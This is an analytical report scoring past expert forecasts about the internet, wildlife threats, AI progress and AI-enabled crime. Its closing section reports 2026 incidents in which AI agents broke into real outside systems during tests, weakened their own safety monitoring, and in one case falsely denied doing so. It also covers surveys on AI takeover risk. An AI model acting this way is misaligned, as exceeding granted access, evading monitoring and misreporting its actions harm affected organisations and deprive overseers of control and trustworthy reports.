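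Critics now blame social media for political polarisation, false information, harassment and poor mental health among teenagers. In 2004 the organisers asked directly about polarisation. They asked whether people agreed that by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that "filters out information that challenges their viewpoints", which would further polarise politics and make consensus difficult or impossible. Only 32% agreed, and 37% disagreed. This prediction tied for the least agreement of the 14 in the survey, while the prediction of a devastating attack had the most.

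Americans' dislike of the opposing party did grow over that decade. The other half of the prediction has less support, because studies of browsing records have found that most people read either fairly varied political news or very little of it. The internet also may not have caused the polarisation, which was already rising before most people were online. In 2017, three American economists found that polarisation had risen most among older people, who used the internet least.

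Experiments have not resolved the matter. For three months during the 2020 election campaign, researchers working with Facebook's owner, Meta, showed about 23,000 users roughly a third less like-minded content and detected no change in their polarisation. In 2025 another team reordered the feeds of volunteers on X for ten days to show either less or more of the hostile partisan content, which shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the team estimated that feelings in the country as a whole had taken about three years to change that much.

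Respondents to the 2004 survey were more willing to believe that "groups of zealots" in politics and religion, and groups advocating violence, would grow by 2014 through online networks, with 48% agreeing and 22% disagreeing. By 2014 Islamic State was recruiting many foreigners online. Yet the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that tracks American extremists, counted just under 800 hate groups that year, only slightly more than in 2004. It had counted over 1,000 in 2011 and would again in 2018. It attributed part of the drop in 2014 to extremists leaving formal groups for the internet, so a falling count could even be evidence for the prediction.

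The evidence better supports the 56% who doubted in 2007–08 that the internet would make people much more tolerant. According to Elon University (2019), comments in that survey addressed technology's potential to expand "hate, bigotry and terrorism". The scenario's measures of tolerance included fewer hate crimes, but the FBI recorded roughly 8,000 incidents in both 2008 and 2020. Tolerance did grow in some respects, as support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% to 67% of Americans over the same period. Doubting that tolerance would grow greatly is also a much weaker claim than predicting harm, because the 56% would include respondents who expected no change at all.

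### False information and harassment

The best evidence that respondents foresaw false information and harassment is in their written comments. In 2004 one respondent expected "the dissemination of drivel" to crowd out information, and another predicted rumour-mongering and scams. By 2014 there were more warnings. Pew Research Center's *Digital Life in 2025* (2014) sorted the answers to an open question into 15 themes. One was that human vices, including bullying, stalking and "dirty tricks", would have "new capacity to make life miserable for others". An anonymous security specialist expected dirty tricks on social media to spread in election campaigns, and Russian operatives used them in the American election two years later.

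Others predicted the reverse. The software developer Tim Bray expected "myth and ignorance and conspiracy theory to recede to dark corners" where respectable people did not go. The organisers had not asked how likely either outcome was, so a reader in 2014 could not tell which comment deserved more weight.

False information has since contributed to deaths. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp and led Indian mobs to kill more than twenty people. Soldiers in Myanmar drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims out of the country in 2017, and United Nations investigators found that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hatred there. Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent this.

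The share of American adults who told Pew they had suffered more severe forms of online harassment, such as stalking, physical threats or sustained abuse, also rose from 15% in 2014 to 25% in 2020. The 2014 warning that abuse would "evolve and scale" was therefore right, but it was fairly easy to make because online bullying was already common by then.

### The dispute over teenage mental health

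Teenage depression increased sharply in the decade after the 2009–10 survey. In US government surveys, the share of 12-to-17-year-olds who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 9% in 2012 to 16% in 2019. It reached about 20% during the pandemic, then fell to about 15% in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much social media contributed to the increase.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the best-known advocate of the view that social media was a major cause of the decline in adolescents' mental health, because the decline began as smartphones and social media took over teenagers' social lives. In 2025 more than 120 researchers rated 26 claims from his argument and published a consensus statement. Nearly all agreed that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries, and that heavy phone and social media use goes along with poor sleep.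 They considered the evidence on causes much weaker. Critics questioned the choice of both claims and participants.

Two large studies that followed children over time had different results. One, published in 2025, tracked almost 12,000 American children from about age nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This order is consistent with social media causing harm. However, University of Manchester researchers who followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years reported around the start of 2026 that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression the following year. Both studies relied on children's own estimates of their use, and neither could rule out every other cause.

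Experiments are better at identifying causes, but most have involved adults. In one reported in 2025, economists paid some 35,000 American users to leave Facebook or Instagram for one week or six weeks before the 2020 election. The six-week group felt slightly better than the one-week group, by 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25. Effects of that size could not explain the rise in teenage depression. Haidt and his allies reply that such experiments understate the harm, because a teenager who quits alone still lives among friends who are all online. They may be right, but then the experiments cannot confirm their view. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, affects whole groups of friends at once and may eventually provide a better test.

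None of the surveys up to 2014 included a scenario about teenage depression. The comment about "variations of depression" in the 2010 report came closest, and a respondent in 2014 warned of mental "diseases" that would spread online. Neither singled out teenagers or gave a probability. If social media did drive the increase, the surveys largely missed one of its most serious harms; otherwise, respondents were right not to predict it, although few seem to have considered the question.

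## Threats to wildlife: 15 issues reviewed after ten years

In 2009 the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and 22 others carried out a horizon scan, picking 15 little-known issues that might affect wildlife around the world. Sutherland's group has repeated the exercise every year since. Ten years after the first scan, some of the original participants reviewed how the 15 issues had developed. Several of the issues involved new technologies, such as meat grown from animal cells, tiny silver particles, phones that record wildlife, and artificial life.

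Biofuel policies that surprised conservationists helped prompt the first global scan. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon recall that President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006, and the European Union followed with similar policies, before conservationists had discussed the environmental costs. Sutherland and Ockendon thought conservationists could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking for it.

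### From 61 proposals to 15

Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, describe how the panel chose its issues. The participants included academics, professional horizon scanners and staff of conservation charities, government agencies and the insurance market Lloyd's. Each proposed one to four issues, which produced a list of 61. Everyone then recorded whether they had heard of each issue and scored it from 1 to 10. The participants kept the 35 issues with the best scores and another six that they thought deserved discussion.

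Two participants critically examined each of these 41 issues before the panel discussed them in Cambridge in September 2009. Everyone then scored the issues again, and the 15 with the highest average scores made the list. After further discussion by email, the panel dropped one and replaced it with the issue that had the next-highest score.

A score of 10 meant that an issue was poorly known and potentially important. A score of 1 meant that it was either well known, or poorly known but fairly unimportant. The panel made novelty a condition because it wanted to alert researchers and governments to issues they were not yet working on. Climate change itself would have scored 1, however much damage the participants expected from it, so the scores aren't estimates of likelihood.

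Later panels also excluded issues that were already well known. Sutherland, Dias and colleagues left the effect of night-time olive harvesting on roosting songbirds out of *A Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues for 2020* because the press had reported it widely. Sutherland, Atkinson and colleagues left pandemics out of *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues* because the risk was well known, even though societies had not prepared for it. It would therefore be unfair to count a familiar harm as one that a scan missed.

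### The verdicts of 2019

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed scientific literature and news coverage of the 15 issues, and examined how far 12 conservation organisations knew about the issues and worked on them. They concluded that five issues, including microplastics, synthetic meat and mobile sensing, had had "widespread salience and effects". Six had had moderate effects, one had had low effects, and three, including nanosilver and volcanic activity near the poles, had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon add that changes in denitrifying bacteria did not grow in importance, which puts them in one of the two lowest groups.

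The table gives a rough account of all 15 up to 2026.

| Issue chosen in 2009 | Harm or opportunity | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microplastic pollution | Harm | Particles found from ocean trenches to human blood; damage to whole wildlife populations hard to show |
| Nanosilver in wastewater | Harm | No documented widespread damage |
| Synthetic meat | Mostly opportunity | On sale in a few countries since 2020, in tiny amounts |
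| Artificial life | Both | A bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010; no known damage to wildlife |
| Particles sprayed into the stratosphere to cool the planet | Both | No large-scale use |
| Biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil | Both | A growing source of carbon credits; no known large loss of habitat |
| Mobile sensing | Opportunity | Millions of people record wildlife with phone apps |
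| Loss of oxygen from the oceans | Harm | Still under way |
| Changes in denitrifying bacteria, which remove nitrogen from estuaries | Harm | No known widespread change |
| Volcanic activity as polar ice melts | Harm | No eruption clearly attributed to melting |
| Lionfish invading the western Atlantic | Harm | Spread to Brazil; heavy losses of small reef fish in the Bahamas |
| Species crossing the Arctic between oceans | Mostly harm | A few crossings, including a grey whale seen off Israel in 2010 |
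| Moving species to places with a more suitable climate | Both | A few trials; still disputed |
| Forest protection pushing farming onto savannahs and wetlands | Harm | Clearance continues, but the cause is hard to establish |
| Foreign purchases of farmland | Both | Deals covering tens of millions of hectares, many of which failed |

The organisers meant to list more than harms. Sutherland said the issues in an earlier British scan might also bring "great benefits", and IEMA's *Scientists devise list of potential threats to UK* (2008) reported that some of them would turn out to be irrelevant. The ConservationBytes blog post *Scoping the future threats and solutions to biodiversity conservation* (2009) sorted the global list into threats and potential solutions, but described the stratospheric particles as both.

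Because the 15 issues include both opportunities and harms, the overall result is a poor guide to how often the panel's warnings came true. Of the six issues whose outcomes are described above, both opportunities grew in importance but only one of the four harms did. Those six aren't a fair sample, since two of the other issues, lionfish and the loss of oxygen, have also done damage. Still, a reader who hears that 11 of the 15 issues developed could easily assume that 11 harms occurred. *Ten Years On* already serves as a track record for the method, and *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* cites its figures in the introduction.

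### Attention is not the same as effect

The verdict on synthetic meat shows that a review can treat news coverage as evidence of effects. The panel had chosen the issue because replacing livestock could free farmland and reduce greenhouse gases. But meat grown from cells was first sold in Singapore in December 2020, almost two years after the review came out in February 2019. Investors and journalists were interested by 2019, but the meat could not have changed how anyone used land. Plant-based burgers were selling well by then, but they were not the technology the panel described in 2009.

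Counts of scientific papers have a similar weakness. The number published worldwide each year grew by roughly half during that decade, so an issue could gain papers without gaining importance. Publishing the list may also have drawn attention to the issues on it, although that effect is hard to separate from interest that was growing anyway.

Eight of the nine reviewers had helped choose the issues, so they were assessing their own work. They could have counted the April 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano beneath an Icelandic glacier, as a success for the warning about volcanoes and ice, since it grounded flights across Europe, but they concluded that the issue had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon gave a more favourable assessment in their blog post, where they wrote that "almost all" the issues had increased in importance. However, four of the 15 had had low effects or had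 not emerged, and the share of conservation organisations working on an issue had fallen for six of them.

### What the 46 rejected proposals could have shown

To show that the panel chose well, a review would have to judge the 46 rejected proposals by the same standard as the 15 chosen issues. Even an unbiased review of the 15 alone would not be enough, because the participants were well informed and perhaps most of their 61 proposals would have grown in importance.

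Eleven of the 15 chosen issues, or 73%, had at least moderate effects. If 34 of the 46 rejected proposals (74%) had done equally well, the panel could have drawn lots. If only nine had (20%), its choices would clearly have been informative. A result in between would be harder to interpret. With 23 successes among the rejected proposals (50%), the gap would be 23 percentage points and its standard error

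√(0.73 × 0.27 / 15 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 46) = 0.14

A gap of less than twice the standard error could easily be due to chance. Researchers could get a firmer answer by pooling several years, since later panels also started with long lists of issues (96 for *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, for example).

The participants' scores for all 61 proposals would allow a finer test. A researcher could pair each proposal that became important with each that did not, and count how often the panel had scored the important one higher. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. The panel deliberately marked down familiar issues, so the fairest comparison would use only proposals that few participants said at the time they had heard of. The people judging which proposals became important should not know which ones the panel had chosen.

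Proposals that narrowly missed the list would be an especially useful comparison, because the panel rated them almost as highly but did not publicise them. If the issues just above the cutoff later received far more attention than those just below it, publicity would be a likelier explanation than the panel's foresight.

### Early ratings of the 15

There is some evidence on whether people could tell the issues on the list apart. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, by Sutherland, Allison and colleagues, reports that 12 mostly British conservation organisations had rated the urgency of all 15 issues by late 2011. The ratings ran from 1, for an issue the organisation did not plan to follow, to 6, for one it was already committed to acting on.

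Mobile sensing, microplastics and synthetic meat, which were in the top group in 2019, had received median urgency ratings of 5, 3 and 2. Nanosilver, polar volcanoes and denitrifying bacteria had each received a 2. When each of the first three issues is paired with each of the other three, the top-group issue had the higher rating in six of the nine pairs and tied in three, which gives 83% if a tie counts as half.

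That result rests on only six issues. The organisations were also rating how much each issue mattered to their own work, not how likely it was to happen. For instance, a third of them were already using mobile sensing. They gave lionfish the lowest urgency, presumably because few of them worked on Caribbean reefs, where the fish went on to do serious damage.

The ratings also show that more than half of the organisations' representatives had already heard of nine of the 15 "little-known" issues. Only 23% had heard of microplastics, while 92% knew about moving species to suit the climate, so microplastics was the more impressive choice.

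Sutherland and colleagues also asked each organisation what would make it change its rating. Some answers come close to resolution criteria. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds would have reconsidered stratospheric particles if a government or company started "putting aerosols in atmosphere". In 2022 a small American company released balloons over Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The release met the condition as worded, though it was too small to cool anything, so the condition needed a minimum quantity as well as a date.

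Nobody had stated a probability for any of the 15 issues, so the list's calibration cannot be measured. An earlier British scan had scored likelihood separately. The 2020 panel considered likelihood alongside novelty and importance, but gave each issue one combined score. The 2009 list also had no deadline beyond the "near to medium-term future", so the three issues that had not emerged by 2019 were not strictly false alarms, and a warning about volcanoes beneath the Antarctic ice could remain unresolved for centuries.

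### Specific warnings

Sutherland and Ockendon say that the most successful issues are often specific, and give the lionfish invasion as an example. They argue that vague issues are likely to be familiar already and are difficult to respond to. This is sensible advice on writing warnings, but it does not show that specific warnings come true more often. Nanosilver in wastewater was also a specific issue, as was the change in denitrifying bacteria, which researchers had observed in one bay in Rhode Island.

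Lionfish were also easier to predict than most of the issues, because the panel needed only to expect an existing invasion to continue. Lionfish had been in American waters since at least 1992, and by 2009 they had colonised most of the northern Caribbean. In experiments in the Bahamas, young lionfish had already cut the number of young native fish joining reefs by nearly 80%. The panel's warning was easy to check because it named a species, a place and a kind of damage.

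### Later scans

The organisers have looked back at other lists less formally. In the 2021 scan, Sutherland and colleagues revisited the 2011 list and noted that lithium mining and hydraulic fracturing had since caused substantial environmental impacts. They also thought denial of biodiversity loss had begun to emerge more clearly. They discussed only five of the 15 issues on the 2011 list, so we can't calculate a success rate from their examples.

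The environmental news site Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes a similar look back at the 2016 list. It reports that artificial intelligence became part of routine conservation work faster than expected. However, the issue on the 2016 list was artificial superintelligence, which is different from software that identifies animals in photographs.

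Mongabay also reports that international agreements partly averted another threat on the 2016 list, unregulated fishing in the central Arctic. Nine countries and the European Union agreed in 2018 to keep commercial fleets out for at least 16 years. The scan probably contributed little to the agreement, because the five countries around the Arctic Ocean had already made a similar declaration in July 2015. It is also unclear how much fishing the agreement prevented, since ice still covers much of the area and no one has found a stock there worth exploiting. The warning is at best an uncertain case of a self-defeating forecast by the standard applied to the Y2K repairs.

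The organisers' main defence is that they never set out to predict. In 2009 they wrote that they aimed to identify issues early enough for research and policy, and Mongabay likewise describes the goal as preparedness rather than accuracy. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000, or £600 per published issue, not counting the participants' time, so one useful early warning could justify many that come to nothing. But to show that the scans improve preparedness, the organisers would need evidence that organisations acted sooner because of them. The rise and fall in the number of organisations working on each issue cannot establish that.

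Researchers have copied the method in other fields, including biological engineering. In 2017 a British and American group cut 70 issues in that field to 20 and sorted them by when they were likely to matter most. The group placed technologies for responding quickly to new pandemics, including faster vaccine development, more than ten years away. About three years later, people were getting messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19. The group had picked an important issue but badly misjudged its timing, and readers can see the error because the group gave a rough date.

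## Artificial intelligence: surveys of researchers

AI researchers have been predicting the future of their field for more than fifty years, but they have mostly predicted when machines will gain certain abilities, and seldom when harms will occur. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote his 1973 summary of a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Because the question had no deadline, only a takeover could resolve it.

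Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people in 2012–13 and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They gave the worst outcome 18% on average, but groups of respondents differed widely. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad, human-like abilities, gave it 24%. The most-cited AI authors gave it 8%, and members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave it 6%. The conference-goers sent 72 of the replies, so the overall average depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom had invited.

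### Four surveys of conference authors

Later organisers reduced this problem by writing to all researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, or to a random sample of them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, did so in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, the largest of the four.

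| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

With response rates this low, the results could be skewed if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the 5%. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of very capable machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as the rest.

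The larger difficulty is that nobody can score these answers. All four surveys asked respondents to assume that machines had already overtaken people at nearly all work, and then asked about the long run. Even if machines did overtake people tomorrow, there would be no set date for checking the answers.

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction, giving each respondent one of three wordings at random.

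| What AI might cause: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Through future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Through future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers apparently found the disaster more believable when the question described how it might happen. Only the third wording sets a deadline, which is 2123.

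### Milestones that could be scored

The same surveys asked when AI would manage particular tasks, and those answers can now be compared with what has happened so far. In 2016 some respondents estimated the years by which each of 32 tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible". "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

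Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for the laboratory to do the work, so he used the respondents' probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. Where that point fell between two of their dates, he rounded the probability down. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, compared with the roughly 9 the experts had expected. Their Brier score was 0.21.

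Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, and shifting all their dates earlier or later by half made the score worse. But giving every task the same 31% chance, the share he judged had happened, would have scored almost the same, at 0.215. Although choosing that figure would have required hindsight, the experts gained little by giving different tasks different chances. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once at random and got 0.31, which made the experts look considerably better than chance, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

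His score also depends on disputed judgements. He judged that AI had not yet beaten professional testers at all Atari games, but Zhang and colleagues had counted this as done in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Changing that one judgement raises the experts' score to 0.24, slightly worse than the score from giving every task the new average rate.

### The 2016 forecasts in December 2026

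Ten and a half years after the survey, many more of the tasks are feasible. The table updates Levermore's verdicts. Its probabilities are interpolated linearly between the experts' three dates and taken at nine and a half years, again allowing a year for the work. Rounding down would now be misleading, because many tasks had an even chance at exactly ten years. Linear interpolation in 2023 would have given a score of 0.22, almost the same as Levermore's.

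| Verdict in December 2026 | Tasks | Average chance the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Done (18) | Levermore's ten, plus translation, recognising an object after one picture, reading aloud, school essays, all Atari games, publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics competition, and a 5 km race on two legs | 54% |
| Disputed or untested (7) | Two ways of learning an unfamiliar language, phone banking, any new computer game, a Top 40 song, a convincing Taylor Swift song, and working out a virtual world's physics | 46% |
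| Not publicly done (7) | Go with only human amounts of practice, StarCraft from video of the screen, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes, laundry at shop-worker speed, any LEGO set, and a best-selling novel | 65% |

The experts got the total about right. Their probabilities add up to 17 tasks, and between 18 and 25 have been done, depending on how the disputed ones are counted. They were much worse at predicting which tasks would be done. On average, they gave the seven tasks that nobody has publicly done a higher chance than the 18 that have been done. Their Brier score is 0.32 if all the disputed tasks failed and 0.33 if all succeeded, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance.

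Mathematics accounts for two of the largest errors. The experts gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam competitors by 2051, but in late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on a recent paper, on which the best human had scored 90. They gave it an even chance of proving publishable theorems by 2066. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes how an Anthropic model settled a question that had been open for decades. The forecast for the race was almost exactly right. The experts gave it an even chance by 2026, and that April a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human record.

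Much of the remaining error comes from games that may no longer interest the laboratories. A leading company could probably master Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari test within a year if it tried, which is enough to count as "feasible". Counting those three as successes improves the score to about 0.25. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019 when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". Newer questions are even more specific. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability on a named benchmark by the end of 2026. Forecasting tournaments have used similar questions.

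The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2016, respondents asked when there would be an even chance of an AI-written Top 40 song gave a median answer of ten years. Others, asked how likely this was within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore scored only the first kind of answer, so his result does not cover the second.

The 2022 survey did worse than the 2016 survey had at first. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted nine milestones that came sooner than respondents expected and none that came later. ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done, including winning at poker. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. The median predicted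 date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, which partly fits his explanation. New results should also have affected the predictions, but AI advanced well in most of those years, so the dates should have moved earlier.

Even a perfect record of predicting when AI would perform these tasks would be little evidence that researchers can predict harm. A researcher could correctly predict that AI would be able to imitate any voice by 2026 without knowing how many people would use it to steal.

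### Eleven worrying scenarios

In the 2023 survey's most detailed questions on harm, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For each scenario, more than 30% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that these answers, like other concern ratings, mix likelihood with severity.

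The table gives the shares for the five scenarios that most respondents found substantially or extremely concerning. The others follow in order of the share of respondents who found them extremely concerning.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | How one could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread | 86% | Already true in 2023; a useful question would ask about deaths or losses that an official inquiry traced to it |
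| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | Experiments can measure persuasion, but hardly its effect on a whole country |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | An attack above a stated death toll, if investigators find that AI gave essential help |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control people | 73% | Already happening in 2023; one could count the governments using a named kind of surveillance |
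| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | Official statistics measure inequality, but not AI's share of it |
| AI bias makes injustice worse | – | Send a hiring system matched applications that differ only in sex or race |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | – | A stated number of deaths and an inquiry into the cause |
| People spend less time with one another because of AI | – | Time-use surveys, though other causes would be hard to exclude |
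| Automation leaves most people economically powerless | – | The employment rate and the share of income that comes from work |
| AI with the wrong goals gains power and displaces human decision-makers | – | Only with a list, made in advance, of decisions that people must still control |
| Automation leaves people struggling to find meaning | – | The same questions about well-being, repeated every few years |

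None of these questions, as worded, can show that a respondent was wrong, but about half could be scored if they included a threshold, a date and a named source.

Surveys of specialists in AI safety have had similar limits. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* describes one sent to 135 safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. Its organisers wanted to know which disaster scenarios the researchers found most likely, and deliberately did not ask how probable the risks were.

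### Early surveys on ethics

Pew and Elon used broad scenarios for AI, as they had in their internet surveys. In 2018 they asked 979 technology experts and others whether AI would leave most people better off in 2030 than in 2018, or would reduce their independence so much that they were not better off. The good outcome was chosen by 63% and the bad one by 37%. By Manski's reasoning about yes-or-no answers, the 37% is consistent with respondents giving the bad outcome an average probability anywhere from about 19% to 69%. The question also left out people who might keep their independence and still be worse off, for example because they had lost their jobs.

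In a survey published in 2021, 68% of 602 respondents doubted that most AI systems would follow ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good" by 2030. They may well be right, but the organisers named nobody to decide which systems qualify. Around the same time, a European Union project called SHERPA ran a Delphi study that collected and rated ethical problems with AI. Such ratings help in setting priorities, but they are not dated predictions.

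### Twenty crimes, ranked in 2019

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) lists harms that are easier to compare with events. For the paper, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government met for two days at University College London in February 2019. They rated 20 possible crimes by how much harm and profit each would bring, how easily criminals could commit it, and how hard it would be to stop. Audio and video impersonation ranked highest. In the table, "yes" means at least one well-documented case, even if the scale is unknown.

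| Crime | Threat group | Has it happened by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | Yes, with losses of millions of dollars in single cases |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No known attack |
| Tailored phishing | High | Yes; AI's share of the total is unknown |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Only minor cases, such as stopping robotaxis with traffic cones |
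| Large-scale blackmail | High | Yes; in 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model to extort at least 17 organisations |
| AI-written fake news | High | Yes, though its effects are disputed |
| Criminal use of military robots | Medium | No known case |
| Fraudulent "AI" products | Medium | Yes; US prosecutors have charged sellers |
| Poisoning training data | Medium | Researchers have shown how; no well-documented major crime |
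| Cyberattacks that use machine learning | Medium | Yes; a Chinese state group used an AI agent against about 30 organisations in 2025 |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | Criminals use piloted drones; no confirmed autonomous attack |
| Shutting victims out of online services | Medium | No well-documented AI case |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Yes; fraudsters in China animated stolen photographs to pass tax checks |
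| Manipulating markets by misleading trading algorithms | Medium | No well-documented case |
| Exploiting biases in algorithms | Low | People manipulate rankings, but few cases are clearly crimes |
| Burglary by small robots | Low | No known case |
| Evading AI detection | Low | Probably common, but hard to count |
| AI-written fake reviews | Low | Yes, and common |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Yes; an American admitted in 2025 to using chatbots that posed as his victim |
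| Forged art or music | Low | Yes; AI songs have appeared under dead musicians' names |

On this rough count, four of the six high threats have happened, as have three of the eight medium ones and at least three of the six low ones. The ranking therefore did little to separate crimes that would occur from crimes that would not, but that was only part of its purpose. The participants put fake reviews near the bottom because they do little damage, so the rating is not wrong just because such reviews are common. The organisers were looking about 15 years ahead, so it is too early to call the threat from driverless vehicles a false alarm.

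The threat ranked highest at the workshop has since occurred. Weeks after the workshop, the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a fraudster who imitated his boss's voice, apparently with voice-cloning software. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, including the finance chief, were fake.

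The scale of AI impersonation is harder to measure. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2024, up from $1.2 billion in 2020, but most impostors don't need AI. The FBI recorded about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, or about 4% of all reported losses from internet crime. These figures include other AI-assisted frauds as well as impersonation. The true figure could be higher, because victims of a good imitation may never learn that software produced it.

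Phishing shows the same gap between AI's capabilities and recorded crime. In a 2024 experiment with about a hundred people, 54% of those sent personalised, AI-written messages clicked on a link. Messages by human experts did equally well, while generic ones got 12%. Yet phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024. Complaints are a poor measure of attacks, but they do not show the surge that the experiment might suggest.

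None of the 20 headings named sexual images made without consent, which became one of the most widespread abuses of the technology. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and more than 3,000 in 2025. The workshop's examples of impersonation, its top threat, involved money, access to secure systems and the reputations of public figures. Those examples would not have led a reader to prepare for sexual images, although many such images show real people and could be classed as impersonation.

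### Loss of control and the disclosures of 2026

Fears that AI would escape human control were harder to compare with events until 2026, when developers disclosed several relevant incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

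Other developers had similar cases. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) reported one at Meta. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

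OpenAI's agents also weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). The agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The closest match in any of the surveys is a 2023 question in which Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Of the respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", and 69% that they would often surprise people. The incidents fit the first trait well, although the question is about 2043. Programs had also been finding unexpected ways to achieve goals long before 2023, so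 the majority was predicting that a known behavior would continue.

Respondents were less sure that AI systems would "take actions to attain power", the only trait with a median estimate below 50%. Whether the 2026 incidents count depends on what "power" means. An agent that weakens its own monitoring gains some freedom from its supervisors, and one that breaks into a company's computers gains access it should not have, but either may do so only to complete a task. Careful judges could therefore disagree about the incidents, even with full records of what the agents did.

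The incidents also resemble a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose argument the 2023 survey summarised as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the 1,322 people who rated the argument, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They deserve some credit for taking it seriously, although they were rating an argument rather than predicting an event.

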